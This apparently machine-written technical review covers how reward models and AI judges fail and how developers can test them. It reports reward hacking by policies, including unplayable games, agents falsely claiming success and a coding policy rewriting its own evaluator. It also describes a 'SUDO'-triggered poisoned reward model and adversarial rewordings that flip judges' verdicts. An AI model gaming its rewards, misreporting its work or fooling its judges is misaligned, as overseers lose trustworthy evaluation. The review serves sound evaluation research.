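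The standard demonstration comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges and optimised policies against other reward models trained to imitate it. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

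where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It returns to its starting level at exp(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out.

The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the amount of preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model.

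How well the usual defence, the KL penalty, works depends on the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true utility plus error and proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and being no more useful than it. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

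Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and occasionally produces a response with an enormous reward. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the starting policy. A new policy could give 1% of its probability to responses with rewards above 1,000, which the starting policy produces once in a billion. This raises the average reward by more than 10, but the KL divergence is only about

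0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000000001) ≈ 0.16

Giving 0.01% of the probability to rewards above 100,000 also raises the average by more than 10, and the divergence falls to about 0.0025. If the chance of a reward above t were exp(−t) instead, raising the average by the same amount using rewards above 1,000 would require a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, optimisation makes utility grow without limit as the penalty weakens.

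The theorem for heavy tails shows that these policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the rewards from Starling 7B-alpha were close to normally distributed. An adversarial search found token sequences with higher rewards, but they were so improbable that using the best sequence 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of about 13, for an increase of only about 0.02 in the average reward.

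However, Starling 7B-alpha also had the lowest accuracy on MBPP+ in Gui and colleagues' tests, where best-of-32 was 16.5 points worse than a random choice. A reward model whose scores look normally distributed on chat responses can therefore still choose badly on other tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on utility in practice, and that this explains why Gao and colleagues saw a decline without obvious heavy tails. For example, scores could be noisier for bad responses.

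### Correlation under a base policy

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a substitute reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. It finds that, across all possible policies, almost no useful substitute qualifies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) only requires a proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. It defines reward hacking as the case where a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, so a proxy can agree with the true reward on average and still give worse results when optimised.

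In one example, a few self-driving cars in a traffic simulator try to shorten everyone's commute. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, under normal driving, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. The cars optimised for average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so it barely affected the original correlation.

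Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much true reward a given correlation can guarantee. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The term χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, averaged over the actions the new policy takes, minus 1.

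The bound is simple to apply to best-of-N, whose χ² is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1) for any reward model. If the scores are normal, the bound guarantees an improvement only when the correlation within prompts is above 0.42 for N = 4, 0.76 for N = 16 and 0.91 for N = 64. These are worst-case figures, and most of the combinations that Gui and colleagues tested did far better. But they show how quickly a given correlation stops guaranteeing an improvement as selection gets stronger. At r = 0.5, best-of-16 gains 0.88 standard deviations in the benign case, while the bound allows a loss of up to 1.13.

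The bound is also a reason to penalise χ² instead of KL divergence. The policy that gave 1% of its probability to one-in-a-billion responses had a KL divergence of only 0.16, but its χ² is about 100,000, so a χ² penalty would discourage this policy much more strongly than a KL penalty would.

In an RLHF experiment where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, the base policy earned 16.37, and training without any penalty lowered this to 9.16. Training earned 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best χ² penalty, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

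## Where well-rated reward models have failed

Researchers have documented several reward models that scored well overall but badly on a particular kind of case. These failures had different causes, and exposing them would have required different kinds of tests.

### Judges that accept failed computer tasks

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates websites and applications by clicking, typing and running commands. Developers often ask a vision-language model to judge whether the agent completed its task, and use the verdict as a reward. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such judges on 1,019 agent runs on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Each judge received the task, the last five screenshots, and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions at every step.

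Three annotators independently labelled every run as a success or a failure, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The labels record whether the agent did what the user asked, not which of two responses someone preferred, so 90% accuracy here is not comparable to 90% agreement with chatbot voters, who often disagree because their tastes differ.

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human verdict on 89.7% of runs, close to the 90% that Sun and colleagues describe as a common working standard for a reward used in training. On a subset of 284 hard runs, its accuracy was 69.7%. Since 198 of those runs were failures, a judge that always answered "fail" would have the same accuracy.

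| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Successes accepted, all runs | Failures caught, all runs | Accuracy, hard runs | Successes accepted, hard runs | Failures caught, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
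| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0% | 99.1% | 54.9% | 31.4% | 97.7% | 2.5% |
| Always "fail" | 56.8% | 0% | 100% | 69.7% | 0% | 100% |

Opus 4.8 correctly labels about 70% of successes and about 70% of failures. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is 69.7%, which is still much better than the 50% a judge would get by always answering "fail".

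The researchers chose most of the hard runs from those on which the annotators had disagreed, and deliberately raised the share of failures. The 69.7% is therefore not a rate to expect in ordinary use. The overall figure also includes the hard runs. Opus 4.8 was right on about 97% of the other 735 runs.

People also found the hard runs difficult. When three trained annotators disagree on a yes-or-no verdict, at most two of them are right, so their average accuracy on such runs cannot exceed 67%. These runs make up most of the hard set, and the best judge's accuracy on the whole set was about equal to that limit.

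### Why the judges are lenient

Most of the judges accepted failed runs about three times as often as they rejected successful ones. Accepting an incomplete task accounted for two-thirds of all their errors and was the most common error for every judge.

Leniency does more damage when the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose a developer uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reward, with the same error rates as on the full set. If the policy succeeds on 43% of its runs, as in the benchmark, about 21% of the rewarded runs are failures. If it succeeds on only 10%, as it might early in training on difficult tasks, nearly two-thirds of the rewarded runs are failures.

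Sun and colleagues trace the leniency to the agent's own account of its work. When they removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots a judge received moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5% to 7% of verdicts. That is no more than chance variation, since asking the same judge again with some randomness changed 6% to 9%. The judges evidently rely mostly on the text, and in many failed runs the text ends with a claim of success. In one example, the agent reported that the job was done even though the command the task required never appeared on the screen.

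These experiments do not isolate the effect of the closing claim. Removing the agent's reasoning but keeping its list of actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, so the list provides much of the useful information. The text also helps on balance, since accuracy falls without it. The evidence that false claims mislead judges comes mainly from the errors themselves. A more direct test would delete or reverse the closing claim and leave everything else unchanged.

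On OSWorld, an older benchmark with its own program-based checks, 88% of the judges' errors were false acceptances. The problem was worse on runs longer than 16 steps, where accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and the share of failures that judges accepted rose from 20% to 37%. The researchers' explanation is that five final screenshots cannot confirm that a long task is complete. But accuracy showed no trend when they varied the number of final screenshots from one to 16 on their own benchmark, so supplying more images is not enough.

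Combining judges barely helps either. A majority vote of the top three was about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge. The judges tend to fail on the same runs, even when they come from different companies. If three judges with 89.5% accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 97% of the time.

The researchers also calculate that at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of runs. This figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because a pool with one judge that always answers "success" and another that always answers "fail" would reach 100%, and it is difficult to know which judge to believe. Having judges reason for longer raised accuracy by 2.8 points for a weak model but only 0.4 for a strong one.

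The researchers trained a judge with 9 billion parameters on nearly 100,000 judgments they had collected, deliberately including many failed runs. On the hard set, the share of failures it caught rose from 14% to 58%, while the share of successes it accepted fell from 98% to 66%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, rose from 56% to 62%. Most of the change on hard runs therefore came from the judge becoming stricter, and a smaller part from it getting better at telling success from failure.

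### A reward that did not test whether games worked

A policy can also learn to exploit whatever its reward leaves out. *CogEvol* describes this happening to a model that writes interactive educational web pages, including simulations, diagrams and games. The original reward came from vision-language judges that scored screenshots for appearance, content and layout on different screens, but it didn't test whether buttons worked or games responded to the player.

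The developers noticed the problem while training a model with 4 billion parameters. Games were the model's weakest type of page, so they made games a third of its training examples, but its game score fell by 12.1 points. An earlier run with few games had left the score unchanged. Training on more games had taught the model to produce attractive opening screens for games that people could not play.

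They then added an automated browser that operates each page's controls, and gave zero reward to pages that did not work. When they retrained from the same starting point, with the same data and schedule, the game score rose by 5.8 points instead of falling by 12.1. Since only the reward had changed, this is strong evidence that the original reward caused the decline.

The larger, 27-billion-parameter version of the model shows how an average can hide such a failure. The developers trained one copy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then scored both on 500 pages using the corrected reward.

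| Type of page | Pages | Trained with the original reward | Trained with the corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 197 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Learning pages | 133 | 67.2 | 66.1 |
| Diagrams | 72 | 66.0 | 64.4 |
| Games | 60 | 18.8 | 57.6 |
| 3D visualisations | 20 | 57.6 | 64.8 |
| Code exercises | 18 | 59.1 | 53.6 |
| All pages | 500 | 59.6 | 63.7 |

The gap on games is 38.8 points, but games are only 12% of the pages, so the overall scores differ by just 4.1 points. Without the games, the model trained with the original reward would score slightly higher, at 65.1 against 64.5. During this stage of training, its game score dropped from 54.6 to 18.8, while its overall score barely moved, from 60.5 to 59.6. The screenshot-based judge measured the drop on games as only 9.7 points.

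Scoring both models with the corrected reward favours the one trained on it, so independent evidence matters. When people tested pages by hand, 6 of 24 from a build trained with the original reward were unusable, compared with 3 of 30 from the corrected model. All eight of the corrected model's games were playable on entry. The samples were small and the prompts differed. In a separate check on 127 computer-science topics, 116 pages from the original-reward model ran without browser errors, compared with 123 from the corrected model. Both results agree with the game scores, though neither is conclusive alone.

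### What the later agreement check could show

The corrected reward had a Spearman correlation of 0.749 with human ratings on the 128 pages described earlier. The developers also calculated the correlation for the visual and content judges alone, leaving out the browser test, the layout checks for other screens and the score of zero for broken pages.

| Version of the reward | Spearman's rho | Pearson's r |
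|---|---|---|
| Visual and content judges only | 0.741 | 0.715 |
| Full reward | 0.749 | 0.675 |

The additions that repaired the games raised the rank correlation with human judgments by only 0.008 and lowered Pearson's r. A developer comparing the two versions by rank correlation would have had almost no reason to prefer the full reward, and one using Pearson's r would have chosen the version without the browser test.

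The correlation may also overstate the reward's usefulness in training, because it pools pages from a weak model and a strong one. The reported figures do not show how well the reward ranks one model's pages for the same prompt, which is what the training algorithm, GRPO, depends on.

Pearson's r fell mainly because the full reward deliberately gave zero to 18 pages that did not respond to a user, while the human rater gave 13 of them some credit for their visible content. The disagreement was small, since the rater's average for the 18 was only 0.32 out of 5, but it matters in training. Partial credit for appearance would let the policy raise its reward by making broken pages prettier, as happened with the games. Because the full reward gives these pages zero, the policy can gain only by making them work.

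A training reward should not always aim for maximum agreement with human ratings, because a rating describes the quality of an existing page, while a reward also affects which pages the policy will produce next. A developer who departs from human ratings for this reason should record the rule and report agreement with and without the affected cases, so that readers can more easily tell deliberate disagreements from errors.

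The check was more useful for revising the judges' instructions. Under the earlier instructions, 91% of the pages from one untrained 27-billion-parameter model received the top mark for scientific correctness. More specific descriptions of each grade reduced this to 3% and raised the two judges' rank correlation with human judgments from 0.672 to 0.741. The new descriptions also produced more varied scores for training.

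### Robot rewards that lack examples of bad behaviour

Developers also use reward models to judge videos of robots. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that these models score robots too highly because they were trained on too few examples of robots behaving badly. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations because failures are slow and sometimes dangerous to collect, and researchers often filter them out.

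The usual test of such a reward model can hide this weakness. It measures the rank correlation between the model's scores and the order of frames in a video of an expert performing a task. A good model should give later frames higher scores, because the task is closer to completion. However, a model that scored frames only by elapsed time would also achieve a perfect correlation, and it would give the same rising scores to a video of a robot spilling a drink.

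Tian and colleagues instead compared three reward models with human judgments from RoboArena, a project in which people run several robot policies on the same task, without knowing which is which, and score each attempt from 0 to 100. The researchers took pairs of attempts with different human scores and counted how often each reward model gave a higher total reward to the attempt with the higher human score.

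Of the three models, ReWiND trains on expert demonstrations and on artificial failures made by altering those demonstrations. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to score the frames. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to estimate progress.

| Task | Pairwise accuracy of the three models |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 72–77% |
| Turning objects and pouring | low to mid 60s |
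| Using tools | 52–62% |

The models usually recognised the better attempt on the simplest tasks, but were only slightly better than guessing on tool use. In one video from the researchers' own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising their scores as the lid approached the table.

Some of the decline could come from the human judgments. Only one evaluator scored each attempt, so the results do not show whether people also agree with each other less about tool use than about moving objects. The collision with the bowl is harder to explain this way, because the instruction explicitly forbade it.

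To test their explanation, the researchers gave GVL examples of failures in its prompt. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects, but not on tool use. Adding frame-by-frame scores that showed when the reward should fall raised accuracy by about 10% on tool use and pouring.

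This supports the view that missing examples are part of the problem. But the examples came from the same benchmark and tasks as the test, and the researchers chose the frame-by-frame scores partly by using human preferences from that benchmark. The gains may be smaller on tasks for which a developer has no examples of failure.

### A change of language or dataset

A reward model can also lose accuracy when only the language changes. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an early open reward model on pairs of summaries. They machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the human labels from the English pairs.

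| Translated text | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Source texts (the prompts) | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Summaries (the responses) | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries cut the model's accuracy advantage over guessing by about 30%, from 22.3 percentage points to 15.7. Its confidence did not fall to match, so its probabilities also became less reliable. Part of the loss may come from the translation itself, which can make good and poor summaries harder to tell apart.

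In another experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the summaries. When the changes were modest, accuracy fell faster than confidence and calibration got worse. When they were severe, confidence also collapsed and calibration became better than on the original text. A low calibration error on unfamiliar data may therefore only mean that the model is unsure of everything. Replacing the source texts with random words reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model judged summaries largely without checking them against the source.

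That reward model is old and small, but more recent ones can also do poorly on a new dataset in the same language. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested four of them on two sets of English response pairs. One set came from Anthropic's human judgments of harmlessness. The other paired reference answers to TruthfulQA questions with answers from two older language models.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Anthropic pairs | TruthfulQA pairs |
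|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 61.9% | 28.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 83.0% | 63.8% | 28.4% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 41.8% | 73.9% | 63.6% |
| Beaver-7B | 27.8% | 53.0% | 14.4% |

The best model on RewardBench 2 ranked only third on the Anthropic pairs, where a model with less than half its benchmark score did 12 points better. Disagreement among people may limit accuracy on those pairs, but it cannot explain that gap.

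The TruthfulQA results call for more caution. The language models' answers counted as wrong based on an automatic measure of their similarity to the reference answers, so some answers labelled as wrong may have been correct. The reference answers may also differ in style from the generated ones. An accuracy far below 50% means a reward model consistently preferred the answers labelled as wrong, which could reflect their style as much as their content.

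Poisoned-Reward-7B was trained on data in which 10% of the examples had been deliberately corrupted so that a trigger word, "SUDO", would reverse its preferences. It was the most accurate of the four models on the Anthropic pairs, but adding the trigger to the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct verdicts. An ordinary test set would not reveal this flaw because its prompts almost never contain the trigger.

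### Style, length and rewording

Reward models can also score answers on features that often accompany quality rather than on quality itself. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so a reward model could not succeed by recognising which answer came from a stronger language model.

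The researchers made three versions of every answer: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings and other formatting. They then compared every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one. In a third of these comparisons, the wrong answer was more detailed or had more formatting.

On one benchmark, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model at the time, was right in 70.1% of all comparisons but only 46.6% of those where the wrong answer was longer or more elaborately formatted. Those comparisons make up a third of the total, so its accuracy on the rest was about 82%. The overall figure therefore depends on how often style favours the right answer, a proportion that the benchmark's designers set and that may differ among a developer's users.

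A different reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a general remark about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, so best-of-N would have chosen the longest and worst of the three answers.

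These labels mostly concern correctness or safety, and some readers might prefer a detailed answer with one small mistake to a correct one-sentence answer. A reward model that fails this test may therefore agree with some people. The result still matters, and this possible gap between preference and correctness is a reason to test correctness separately.

Rewording can reverse a reward model's choice even when neither answer gains in length or formatting. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* searched for such rewordings, starting only with pairs that the reward model ordered correctly. The procedure finds the five words or word fragments in each answer that most influence the score, prompts GPT-4o to reword those parts without changing the meaning, and repeats this up to 15 times.

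On the Anthropic pairs, the paraphrase search reversed between 31% and 53% of the correct choices, depending on the reward model. It reversed 41% for the model that scored 87.0% on RewardBench 2. These rates overstate how often an ordinary paraphrase would change a verdict, because the search keeps trying paraphrases until it finds one that does. They are a better guide to what could happen during optimisation, which also searches for wording that raises the score.

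Some of the rewordings may have changed qualities that people were judging, such as tone. One preferred reply gently told a person who drank to relieve stress that alcohol seemed to be a way of calming down. The new version began with "Wow" and called alcohol the person's "go-to". Someone who preferred the original for its tact might not prefer the new version, so the true rate of unjustified reversals could be lower than reported.

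A cruder method added one sentence calling the worse answer helpful and safe, and another warning that the better answer might be harmful. With up to five attempts per pair, this reversed 27% to 76% of the reward models' correct choices on the Anthropic pairs. Self-praise in an answer is weak evidence of its quality, as is an agent's claim to have finished its task.

In an extreme case, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents nonsense that a top-ranked reward model scored above sensible answers from GPT-5.

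### Four causes

**Missing data.** The training data for the robot reward models included few real failures, and the early summary model was trained on English. A model trained only on successes cannot learn how often it will mistake a failure for a success. For the same reason, Tian and colleagues doubt that estimates of a model's uncertainty can replace examples of bad behaviour. Adding the missing kind of data can help, but adding more of the usual kind may only raise accuracy on cases the model already handles well.

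**Unmeasured qualities.** The original game reward used only still images, so more human ratings of those images could not have revealed whether a game worked. Other defects, such as pages that mixed two languages, remained after the developers corrected this by measuring something new. *CogEvol* says they remained because the reward still did not penalise them. Robot videos also omit force and touch, though people can still spot many of the failures in them.

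Surface cues such as length, formatting and confident claims of success often accompany good work, so a reward model that relies on them can do well on an ordinary test set. The weakness appears only when the cues don't match the quality of the work. Such mismatches may be rare in a random sample but become common when responses are selected for high scores.

**Shared human error.** Sometimes human labellers make the same mistake as the reward model. When senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates for the hard set of computer tasks, they found 18 that were labelled wrong. Human voters in the PPE benchmark also tended to favour longer responses, so a reward model's preference for length may come partly from people. Asking more people who share a mistake will not expose it, but checking whether a program works, comparing against a known answer or asking a more careful expert can.

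## Sampling and testing for rare failures

Most of these failures would rarely appear in a random test set, so a developer has to look for them deliberately. This requires extra human judgments on unusual cases, and new judgments each time the policy changes.

### Oversampling rare cases

In the earlier mixture, the reward model is 80% accurate on the 97% of pairs that are routine and 40% accurate on the 3% that are edge cases. A random sample of 1,000 pairs contains about 30 edge cases, so the developer can estimate accuracy on them only to within 18 points either way. That is enough to show that the reward model does worse on edge cases than on routine pairs, but not that it does worse than guessing. With 300 edge cases, the margin shrinks to about 6 points, which is enough to show that the reward model does worse than guessing on them.

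Finding 300 edge cases by random sampling would take about 10,000 pairs, or 30,000 judgments at three votes per pair. A simple filter, such as a language detector or a keyword search, can reduce the number of judgments needed. The developer draws 300 pairs from those the filter selects and 700 from the rest, a method called stratified sampling.

The raw accuracy on this sample would be 68%, because edge cases make up 30% of it. Weighting each group's accuracy by its share of real traffic, 3% for edge cases and 97% for the rest, removes the bias and gives the 78.8% calculated earlier.

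If items have different chances of selection, the developer weights each one by 1 divided by its chance. Every item needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot make up for items that could never be selected.

| Sample | Margin on edge cases | Margin on routine cases | Margin on the overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random pairs | ±18 points | ±2.5 points | ±2.5 points |
| 700 routine pairs and 300 edge cases | ±6 points | ±3.0 points | ±2.9 points |

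A filter that misses some edge cases makes them harder to find, but it does not bias the overall figure, because those cases still count in the other group.

### What a clean result rules out

If a developer tests n independent cases for serious failures and finds none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

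If 30 test cases show no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%, and after 300 it could still be 1%. Even 1% can be too high if the failures get the highest scores, because best-of-16 sampling takes 15% of its choices from the top 1% of scores.

Experts make fewer labeling mistakes than non-experts, but using experts doesn't reduce the sampling error that comes from having only thirty labels. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide to testing language-model judges, nevertheless calls thirty labels from a domain expert "infinitely better than 300 from non-experts".

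### Where to look

The next table shows an example of a full test, assuming three votes per pair and two more on pairs where the raters disagree.

| Cases | Number | New judgments | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified sample of current traffic | 1,000 pairs | 3,000 | Very rare failures |
| Pairs on which raters split | 100 of the pairs above | 200 | Errors on which raters agree |
| Pairs on which reward models disagree | 200 pairs | 600 | Errors that the models share |
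| The policy's highest-scored responses, each paired with a random response to the same prompt | 300 pairs | 900 | Good responses with low scores, and flaws that appear later in training |
| Matched pairs that differ in one surface feature | 100 pairs for each of five features | 1,500 | Features that nobody thought to vary |
| Known bad outputs | 300 outputs | None | New kinds of failure |

At two minutes per judgment, the 6,200 judgments take about 200 hours. The 30,000 judgments needed to find 300 edge cases by random sampling would take 1,000 hours. Each judgment would take much longer for long research reports or recordings of computer tasks.

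**Split votes** can reveal unclear instructions or real differences in taste, but they also contain a lot of noise. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% at best when they tested it against one random vote per pair, and from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Split pairs can therefore help identify disputed kinds of case, but they are a poor test of whether a reward model has improved.

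**Disagreements between reward models** can be found without human labels. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of pairs, and these include 80% of each model's errors. If instead both are wrong on 12% of pairs, they disagree on only 16%, and these include 40% of each model's errors. Models with a common origin are likely to share errors. Ten of the open reward models examined in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) come from five developers, but all ten started from Gemma 2 or a version of Llama 3.

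Best-of-N would select the highest-scored responses. If people do not prefer them to random responses to the same prompts, selection is not helping. This comparison extends the tail statistic to qualities that a program cannot check.

**Matched pairs** test whether a surface feature sways the reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. The model then undid each change in a second rewrite, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the preference models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs.

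The human votes matter because a reward model's preference for a style is not always a mistake. The reward models chose the list-like version 89.5% of the time but conflicted with people on only about 15% of those pairs, since people usually liked the lists too. The conflict rate was over 50% for jargon and vagueness.

*DynaCF* (2026) instead removes formatting, padding or tone from the preferred response and checks whether the reward model's preference flips. When no valid rewrite exists, it sets the pair's sensitivity to zero, so anyone using this measure as a test should exclude those pairs rather than count them as passes.

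A reward model can pass a matched-pair test for a feature and still favour that feature when selecting among responses. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), four reward models did not favour the keyword "AI" in matched pairs, but gave the biased responses higher average scores in best-of-N sampling. Those responses may have differed in other ways that matched pairs hold constant.

**Known bad outputs** help check whether a change has made a judge miss serious failures. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describes 21 automatic evaluators at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Only 0.6% of their flags were correct. The team made them less strict, partly by flagging an output only when it failed all of several runs, and the share of correct flags rose to 49%. All 21 evaluators still caught every case in a set of synthetic, egregious failures. Such a set cannot show whether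 a judge catches less obvious problems. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends including both obvious and subtle failures.

Slices that nobody has thought of are the hardest to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for a reward model's choices and filters them by testing altered responses. From 50 pairs, it found six features that the reward model might be rewarding in place of quality. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model to guide a search for examples it misjudges. Both methods can suggest new slices, but people still need to judge whether the examples are failures.

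Reviewers can read a random sample without a theory about what might be wrong. By the rule of three, 300 random cases have a 95% chance of including at least one example of any pattern that makes up 1% of traffic. The reviewer still has to recognise the example as a failure. Mistakes that people and the reward model share need an outside check.

### Comparing many slices

A useful report gives the accuracy, number of pairs and confidence interval for every slice. But testing more slices produces more false alarms. With 20 independent slices and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

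The slice with the lowest measured accuracy will also tend to look worse than it is. If the true accuracy is 80% on all 20 slices and each has 30 pairs, the lowest result will average about 66%. A developer who then retrains the reward model and retests that slice will probably see a large improvement, even if the retraining did nothing.

Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 controls false alarms, but keeping the intervals as narrow as before then takes about 2.4 times as many pairs. Using the first test as a screen and collecting fresh pairs only for the slices that look bad often takes fewer pairs. A test on a small slice can also miss a real problem. With 30 pairs, it would miss a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% about three-quarters of the time.

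### When to collect new judgments

A developer needs fresh judgments after each round of training and whenever the use changes, such as when the product adds a language. Nie and colleagues found that old judgments can lose their value quickly. They collected human preferences in four batches in late 2024 as they updated their chatbot, and after each batch they trained a reward model on all the data so far. The table shows the models' accuracy on each batch, for conversations that annotators read but did not take part in.

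| Reward model's latest data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

New labels restored agreement each time, but accuracy on the next batch was only 56% to 62%. In conversations that annotators held themselves, accuracy was 50% to 55%, little better than guessing. The prompts and the product may also have changed between batches, so the new policies may not explain the whole drop.

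In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether relabelling also improves training. Over four rounds, they labelled the current policy's responses, retrained the reward model and trained a policy against it, with a larger reward model standing in for human labellers. The reward model's scores moved closer to the larger model's, but the gains shrank after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Pooling the data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest round's.

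Restarting from the original policy each time was also safer, because over-optimised policies often failed to recover. The experiments used very small models and a perfectly consistent labeller, so the results may not carry over fully to large models and human labellers.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the reward model shapes the policy and the policy generates the reward model's next training data. If the policy stops producing a certain failure, the new data will no longer contain it. That is another reason to keep old data, along with a fixed set of past failures for testing.

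Some alternatives are cheaper than collecting new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reweights the old pairs to match the current policy's responses. This improved results in summarisation and chat, but it requires knowing how likely the original policy was to generate each response. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found only limited gains from updating a reward model on labels it produced itself, which contain no new information about people's preferences.

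Long training runs also need checks partway through. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a coding experiment in which the policy could rewrite the program that evaluated it. The policy's early attempts to cheat failed and it went back to solving the problems, but it returned to cheating once that earned more reward than further improvement.

### Netflix's weekly check

Netflix uses a language model to judge short, AI-written explanations of why a viewer might like a title. It uses the verdicts to choose which explanations to show and which to send back for revision. Netflix's method of checking these verdicts would also suit a reward model, although the verdicts are not a training reward.

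*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week during its trials, of which people re-rated about 300. The weekly sample includes explanations that the judge accepted immediately, accepted after revision or rejected, and it favours newer titles. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority verdict counts as correct. If each judgment took two minutes, the rating would take about 30 hours a week.

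The system raises an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure. Suppose three raters catch 96%, 90% and 84% of the bad explanations. Their average is 90% and the standard deviation is 6 points, so the judge passes if it catches at least 78%.

This margin is designed to widen when people find the sample difficult. But it also widens when unclear instructions make raters disagree, and a standard deviation based on three raters is very imprecise. The raters, however, have an advantage over the judge because their own votes help determine the majority.

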